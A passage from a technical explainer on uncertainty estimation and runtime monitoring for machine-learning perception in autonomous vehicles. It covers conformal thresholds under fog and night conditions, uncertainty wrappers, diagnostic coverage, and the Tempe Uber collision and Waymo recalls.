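The correction lowers confidence on the second image without affecting the first, which a single temperature cannot do. In tests on text and image classification, it reduced the standard penalty for assigning low probability to the correct label by up to 15 percent. It also reduced by up to 20 percent the number of labels a prediction must include to almost certainly contain the correct one.

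The method chooses both constants on calibration data and assumes that data points come independently from one distribution. The gains were measured on test data from the same source, so they don't show how well the constants would work in a new city. The last row shows a more basic limit. If every network is wrong in the same way, there is no disagreement for c₂ to increase.

### A guarantee for exchangeable images

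Conformal prediction uses calibration data to give a guarantee instead of a better estimate, and it works with any model. It can, for example, limit the share of objects that a detector misses. A detector gives each box a score and discards those below a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. With n calibration images and a limit α on the expected share of missed objects, the developer takes the highest threshold for which

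$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha ,$$

where R̂ is the average share missed in the calibration images. With 99 images and a limit of 20 percent, the detector may miss at most 19.2 percent of the objects in those images. The small margin allows for the next image being worse.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means the calibration images and the new image are equally likely in any order. This holds if all of them are independent draws from the same roads and weather, but not if the calibration images come from a whole year and the new one comes from a foggy morning.

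Taylor and colleagues tested a threshold of this kind in real adverse weather, with a limit of 20 percent on missed objects. A single threshold for fog, rain, sand and snow missed 25.1 percent of objects in fog and exceeded the limit in 98 percent of 200 random splits of the data. A threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28 to 36 percent of objects at night.

Setting a separate threshold for each condition brought the detector back within the limit on missed objects, but sometimes caused many false alarms. There were between 1.6 and 6.2 false alarms per image in fog, rain, sand and snow, and between 43 and 117 at night. A car that braked for every false alarm at night could hardly drive. The detector did not detect 11 to 18 percent of the objects at any score, so no threshold could have met a limit below about 11 percent.

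Conformal methods for numerical predictions depend on the same assumption. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) compared prediction intervals on seven engineering data sets. Under the original conditions, the conformal intervals contained the true value about as often as intended, and the lowest coverage was 94.6 percent. Their coverage fell under moderate shift and collapsed under strong shift, where no method that made a prediction for every case kept its intended coverage. Some versions of conformal prediction allow for shift, but their guarantees depend on how far the new distribution is from the old one, which engineers rarely know.

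### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A vehicle that recognised strange conditions could avoid relying on these probabilities in them. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, argues that this approach has two limits. First, one can know that an input is unfamiliar and still know little about how likely the model is to get it wrong. Second, recognising strange conditions prevents an accident only if the vehicle can then do something safe. For example, an assistance system can hand control to the driver, which is impossible in a car with no steering wheel and a sleeping passenger.

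In Lehmann and colleagues' satellite experiments, clouds changed the features from specialised encoders less than those from general ones, although both lost about as much useful information. The features the final classifier received for a cloudy scene could still resemble those of an ordinary clear one. A detector that measured unfamiliarity by distance in these features would probably also struggle to tell the two apart. Replacing the classifier with a Gaussian process, which is meant to become less certain far from the training data, roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

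Letting the models decline to answer when their confidence was low did not help either. At the highest level of cloud, average accuracy fell to 15 percent, yet the models still answered almost everything. *Semantic Prism* (2026) describes a risk score for street scenes that did much better. In images of fog, night, rain and snow, a wrongly labelled pixel had a higher score than a correctly labelled one in about 91 percent of random pairs, though some confident errors still received a low score.

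The satellite models, like the ensemble that misread the unknown road sign, made confident predictions on inputs that their training had covered least. A low estimate of epistemic uncertainty is therefore weak evidence that a system has no serious gap in what it learned, unless separate tests show that the estimate rises in the conditions that matter.

### One cause for many errors

Fog makes errors cluster even if the yearly average error rate is unchanged. Suppose a thousand cars use the network from the fog example and each classifies one image. About 5 answers are wrong on a clear morning and about 105 on a foggy morning. If errors were independent and had a constant rate of 1 percent, there would usually be between 4 and 16 errors each morning, and 105 would be practically impossible.

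An engineer who entered the 1 percent in a failure budget as if it were a relay's failure rate would miss this difference. Relays that wear out separately do not all fail at once. The network's errors were always systematic in the IEC sense, but they could look random as long as clear and foggy images were mixed. When the weather changes, it becomes clear that most of them share a cause.

That cause can produce both kinds of uncertainty. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) distinguishes shifts that leave the relation between input and answer intact from degradation that removes information about the answer. Dense fog can do both. The network may have had too little training on washed-out colours, which more foggy images would help fix. Training on those images could also make it report an error of 10.5 percent instead of 1 percent. But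 as with the glare on the road signs, training cannot recover information that the fog has removed from the image.

### Integrity levels for unfamiliar conditions

Lohn proposes directly testing performance outside the training distribution. He suggests adding a third kind of integrity level for AI to the existing per-hour and per-demand levels. Certifiers would define degrees of difference from the training data, from "in-distribution" to "very far", estimate how often each occurs in use, and set a required performance for each.

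The proposal contains no numerical limits, but an example with invented ones shows how it might work. Suppose that a function may fail on at most 1 percent of demands, the upper limit for SIL 2:

| Difference from the training data | Share of demands | Permitted failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or none | 95% | 0.3% | 0.285% |
| Moderate | 4.9% | 6% | 0.294% |
| Very large | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% |

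The total is 0.68 percent, so the function meets the limit even if it always fails in the strangest conditions. If these conditions became ten times as common, they alone would reach the 1 percent limit. The certificate would therefore depend on the estimated shares as much as on the tests.

Lohn altered a thousand ImageNet pictures in ten ways, at ten strengths each, and tested five networks to see how quickly performance falls. Accuracy mostly declined gradually, which would make it easier to set requirements for intermediate levels of difference. But many small patches hurt every network more than one large patch covering about the same area. A single scale of difference could therefore put two conditions at the same level even though one is much more dangerous. The unfamiliar road sign from the earlier example might also be misread every time despite looking very similar to known signs.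 Levels based on named conditions, such as fog or foreign signs, would be easier to connect with failures but would cover only the listed conditions.

Failure targets per hour are even harder to meet than targets per demand. Lohn calculates that a system processing ten images per second needs an accuracy of about 99.999997 percent to stay within a limit of one failure in a thousand hours, if every error counts as a failure.

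### Restricting the conditions of use

A manufacturer could reply that the estimate does not have to hold under every shift, because the operator can prevent some shifts and notice others. Lohn mentions confining autonomous vehicles to certain places or to sunny, dry regions, and approving small numbers of a product first to see how they perform. This is a good reply for known conditions, and the fog example shows what evidence it would need.

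The manufacturer has to measure the error rate separately in each condition. With rates of 0.5 percent in clear weather and 10.5 percent in fog, an engineer can calculate the overall rate for any share of fog. An engineer who knew only the 1 percent average would have to allow for the possibility that all the errors occurred in fog, which would make the error rate there 20 percent. With 30 percent fog, the overall rate could then be as high as 6 percent. Both calculations assume that the fog in use is no denser than the fog in the test.

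The restriction also depends on the vehicle recognising the conditions it must avoid. Suppose the operator forbids driving in fog, and fog makes up 30 percent of the winter images. If the vehicle recognises 90 percent of the fog images and stops, the error rate on the remaining images is 0.9 percent. If it recognises only half, the rate is 2.3 percent. Recognising fog may be difficult, since the camera-only weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not isolate it. Visibility sensors or weather reports might do better, and a wrapper around the network could use them to adjust the reported uncertainty.

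Field monitoring has to detect the changes that the restriction does not prevent. In the fog example, an operator could have people label 400 independent images and raise an alarm at ten or more errors. At an error rate of 1 percent, fewer than one check in a hundred would raise a false alarm. At 3.5 percent, the check would detect the change 89 percent of the time. If the target were one error in 10,000 images, detecting the same relative increase would take about 40,000 labelled images. The fog might clear before people had labelled that many, and a condition as rare as the one in Young's bound would probably not appear among the 40,000 images.

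The operator can often notice a change in the weather much sooner than a change in the error rate, because counting foggy images doesn't require anyone to check the network's answers. But to find missed pedestrians, people have to examine images in which the vehicle reported nothing, or compare them with data from another sensor. Judged only by logs of its detections and their confidence, YOLO11m would have looked slightly better calibrated at night than during the day.

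## Runtime monitors and accident investigations

Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE have built monitors that combine test results with information from outside the network, such as readings from a visibility sensor. While the system runs, these monitors calculate an upper limit on the chance that the network's current answer is wrong.

### Three sources of uncertainty

Kläs (2018), in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, attributes the uncertainty in a network's output to model fit, input quality and scope compliance. Scope compliance means that the network is working in the conditions its developers intended. The three sources overlap only partly with aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty:

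| Source | Example with traffic signs | Noise or ignorance? |
|---|---|---|
| Model fit | The network confuses two similar signs in a clear picture | Both |
| Input quality | Rain or a dirty lens hides part of the sign | Mostly noise, but also ignorance if the training pictures contained no rain |
| Scope compliance | A network tested on German signs is used in the United States | Neither, though ignorance is a likely result |

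Kläs divides the model-fit error into bias, variance and irreducible error, and only the irreducible error is data noise. Scope compliance depends on where and when someone uses the network, and a GPS receiver may be enough to check it. A network outside its scope can still be right, for example about a stop sign that looks the same abroad. A car can also leave the scope without crossing a border, because traffic signs change. Kläs notes that Germany introduced, changed or abolished more than 40 of them in 2017.

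Each source has its own check. Ordinary testing measures model fit, sensors can measure input quality, and the vehicle can compare its position and the date with the intended scope. An engineer can make these checks without separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

### Calculating the limit for one group of inputs

Kläs and Sembach introduced the uncertainty wrapper, which covers all three sources, in 2019. It treats the network as a black box and works as follows:

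1. Sensors or separate models measure quality factors such as rain, darkness and distance.
2. A decision tree, trained on cases where the network was right or wrong, divides the inputs into groups with similar error rates. One group, or leaf, might be "no rain, daylight, closer than 15 metres".
3. Engineers run the network on new data that represent the intended scope, and count the errors in each leaf.
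4. They calculate an upper limit on each leaf's error rate at a chosen level of confidence.
5. In use, the wrapper finds the leaf for the current input and combines its limit with the probability that the system is outside its scope.

Suppose that the network made 2 errors on 1,000 calibration inputs in one leaf. The measured error rate is 0.2 percent, but the true rate could be higher. The 95 percent upper limit is the rate p at which two or fewer errors would occur only 5 percent of the time:

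$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{1000}{k}\,p^{\,k}(1-p)^{1000-k} = 0.05 .$$

The solution is p = 0.0063, so the wrapper reports an error probability of at most 0.63 percent, about three times the measured rate. At 99.9 percent confidence the limit is 1.1 percent.

If there is also a 2 percent chance that the vehicle is outside its scope, and the engineer assumes that every answer there is wrong, the limit rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0063, or about 2.6 percent. In an example from Kläs and Jöckel's *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, the network reports the same speed limit of 50 in three situations, but the wrapper's limits on the chance of error are 0.2, 1.7 and 100 percent. A limit of 100 percent means that the vehicle should not rely on the answer.

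Engineers can read the tree and check whether its groups make sense. But its boundaries are sharp, so a pedestrian at 14.9 metres may get a very different limit from one at 15.1 metres. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) tested five smoother methods on simulated pedestrians. Random forests, which average many trees, were the most promising, but all five methods were harder to interpret and needed more computation.

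### Ten pictures of the same sign

A car approaching a traffic sign takes several pictures of it and can combine its model's classifications of them. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) studied how to calculate the uncertainty of the combined classification. They used 1,307 series of images from a German traffic-sign benchmark and added nine kinds of simulated disturbance, including rain, haze and a steamed-up lens. They used weather records and street locations to choose realistic combinations of these disturbances for calibration and testing.

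The network misclassified 7.89 percent of individual images in series of ten. A majority vote over the images seen so far reduced the average error rate to 5.57 percent, and the error rate at the tenth image to 3.69 percent.

Groß and colleagues then compared several ways of estimating the uncertainty of the vote. One multiplies the uncertainties of the single images, so three images with a 10 percent chance of error each give 0.1 percent. Others take the smallest or the largest value in the series. Their own wrapper uses a second decision tree, which also considers how many earlier answers agree with the current vote and how certain those answers were. The Brier score in the table is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Overconfidence measures how far the estimates fall below the actual error rates, and lower is better for both:

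| Estimate for the majority vote | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 0.0498 | 0.00004 |
| Product of all uncertainties | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Smallest uncertainty | 0.0481 | 0.0002 |
| Largest uncertainty | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Wrapper for series | 0.0356 | 0.0 |

The product is by far the most overconfident because it assumes that errors are independent. Groß and colleagues explain that conditions around the car change slowly and lead to "systematic mistakes" across a series. Pai's binomial calculation for the airport sign has the same problem, which Groß and colleagues measured on a real network. The wrapper avoids this problem by learning from complete series how often the combined answer is wrong.

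For 65.9 percent of cases, the wrapper gave an error limit of 0.72 percent at a stated confidence of 99.9 percent. This confidence may be too high if the calculation, like the one for a single leaf above, treats every image as independent. The calibration set contained about 110,000 images but only 392 physical signs, each in 28 simulated situations. In the extreme case where the network either always or never misreads a sign, 392 signs without an error would support a limit no lower than 1.7 percent at that confidence. However, the limits held on a test set of other signs, with no measurable overconfidence.

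*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) puts wrappers around networks that identify types of blood cell. It calibrates them at 99 percent confidence with about 2.3 million measurements from only 33 donors. If the networks work less well for some people, the number of donors matters more than the number of cells.

### The missing scope check

Neither study included the part of the wrapper that checks the scope, because all the data came from within that scope. For example, the blood donors were all healthy, whereas a diagnostic laboratory would also receive samples from sick patients. The published results therefore support the limits for known conditions, but provide little evidence of how well a wrapper would detect that it was operating outside those conditions.

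Other work focuses on this gap. *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (2023) describes a method that measures the statistical distance between the training data and the data the network receives in use, and applies it to German traffic signs. If the distance is too large, the monitor treats the network's predictions as untrustworthy. Fraunhofer IESE's *Artificial Intelligence, uncertainties of Machine Learning* extends this approach to estimate the uncertainty due to context, with traffic signs and person detection as examples.

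Comparing distributions requires a sample of recent images, so engineers must decide how many to collect and how large a distance between the distributions to accept. A car might pass several foreign signs before the sample was large enough. A single unfamiliar sign among hundreds of familiar ones would hardly change the distance.

### Counting the errors that a monitor misses

Safety engineers routinely ask what share of faults a monitor detects, which ISO 26262 calls diagnostic coverage. In *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, Aravantinos and Schlicht propose judging uncertainty estimates the same way. Engineers would list the dangerous faults, such as mistaking a pedestrian for a car, then set a threshold and count how many of these faults the estimate detects. They would not have to decide what an uncertainty of 0.3 means, as long as the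 threshold catches enough faults.

Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues use two related measures in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*. The remaining error rate is the share of all inputs for which the network is wrong but certain, and the remaining accuracy rate is the share for which it is right and certain. For safety, the remaining error rate should be as low as possible. Measuring the remaining accuracy rate as well keeps designers from achieving this with a network that is never certain, which would leave the system always in fallback mode.

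Results in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring* (2021) show how the measures trade off. An ordinary network classified 82 percent of small test photographs correctly, and a monitor rejected answers in which the network had low confidence. The thresholds allowed false alarms on roughly 1 or 10 percent of correct answers. The table converts the published accuracy and acceptance rates into approximate numbers per 1,000 images:

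| | No monitor | 1% false alarms | 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted and correct | 820 | 805 | 720 |
| Accepted but wrong | 180 | 165 | 80 |
| Errors detected | 0% | 8% | 56% |

Even the stricter monitor misses nearly half of the errors, so a safety function could not rely on it alone. The same performance might be acceptable for a low-risk task such as sorting holiday photographs.

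Henne and colleagues compared uncertainty estimators on handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs. Ensembles gave the best trade-off on all three. For digits, a suitable threshold reduced the remaining error rate from 0.3 to below 0.1 percent with only a slight loss. Dropout measured almost no uncertainty in a larger network because switching off parts of the network hardly changed its output. An evidential network did not work reasonably well on traffic signs.

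A low remaining error rate helps only if the system can do something safe when it rejects an answer. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which adopts both measures, states this assumption. The application also determines what rate is low enough. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a factory where people inspect the products a network is unsure about. The requirement might be that fewer than 1 in 10,000 products leave the plant with a defect.

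### Runtime monitoring and random failure

Engineers mostly use runtime diagnostics against random hardware failures, so the success of an uncertainty monitor could suggest that network errors are random too. Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that they are, in a sense, because the network may give a different answer when a pedestrian shifts slightly in the image, and nobody can predict when this will happen. They compare this with hardware that fails in one test and works in the next because its exact physical state, which nobody knew, was different.

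The comparison explains why a monitor is useful, but it treats errors as random because engineers don't understand the network well enough to predict them. That uncertainty is epistemic, whereas the correspondence pairs random failures with aleatoric uncertainty. The errors also remain systematic in the IEC sense. A monitor can detect such an error whether or not the failure is random, as long as the error leaves a sign the monitor can measure.

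### The Tempe collision

Accident investigations show how such errors lead to harm in a complete system. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

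The vehicle's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The NTSB reconstructed how the software then interpreted the lidar data:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Unknown object | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately none and along the neighbouring lane |
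| 2.6 | Bicycle | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | None |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The predicted movements follow a pattern, even though the classifications look erratic. Whenever the classification changed, the software was designed to stop using the object's earlier positions and treat it as stationary. Several seconds of position data could have shown that Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, however the software classified her, but this rule meant it kept discarding these data.

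A correct classification might not have been enough either. The designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross the road outside a crossing, so the software would not have predicted that she would walk into the road. Even after it detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed any braking for one second, during which the car travelled about 19 metres. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary emergency manoeuvres.

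All three causes are systematic under IEC 61508, since only a design change removes them. Uber later revised the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions and no longer delayed braking. According to the NTSB, the revised system began to brake in simulation more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The board determined that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors.

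An uncertainty monitor might have saved Herzberg if the car had slowed down in response. The object had three different classifications within three seconds, so a wrapper like the one for traffic signs would probably have reported high uncertainty. But the estimate would not have led an engineer to the causes. An engineer who blamed noise in the data might have bought a better lidar, and one who blamed gaps in what the model had learned might have collected pictures of people pushing bicycles. Either change could have made the classification steadier, but the software would still have contained the rule that discarded the positions. The design also made no provision for people away from crossings. Because it left out something relevant, this failure is closer to what Gansch and Adee call ontological uncertainty.

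### Recalls over repeated errors

In December 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The vehicles could drive past school buses that had stopped with their warning lights flashing. The defect was in software that the whole fleet used, and Waymo had already installed the remedy, a software update, in November.

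The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported 19 of these errors since the start of the school year, and said that five of them happened in November, after Waymo had updated its software. More cases followed, and the NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026. The update may have removed only some of the causes, which can happen with systematic failures when engineers fix the cases they have seen. The recall does not establish whether the vehicles failed to recognise the signals or recognised them and responded wrongly, so it gives no basis for classifying the uncertainty as aleatoric or epistemic.

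Waymo issued an earlier recall after two of its vehicles in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other in December 2023. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an unusual angle, and the software in both vehicles wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Shared failures like this are to be expected when vehicles run copies of the same program.

*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) argues that manufacturers need to look for such cases in the field because developers cannot foresee every situation. If a manufacturer finds evidence that a risk is greater than estimated, it should reassess the risk and issue an update. In severe cases, a good safety culture requires manufacturers to be able to ground the fleet until they have solved the problem.

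These records are good evidence that errors that look irregular can share a design cause. They are much weaker evidence of how failures correspond to uncertainty, because investigators seldom publish uncertainty estimates. For Tempe, they published a list of classifications but no ensemble disagreement or expected entropy to compare with the causes. Accident records also omit most errors that harmed nobody, so we cannot use them to estimate how often high uncertainty was a false alarm.

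A better test would need recordings from many incidents and uneventful trips, with the monitor's estimates for each frame. Investigators who had not seen those estimates would determine the cause of each error. Researchers could then check whether high epistemic estimates occurred more often before failures that more training data later corrected, and whether high aleatoric estimates occurred more often before failures that required a different sensor.
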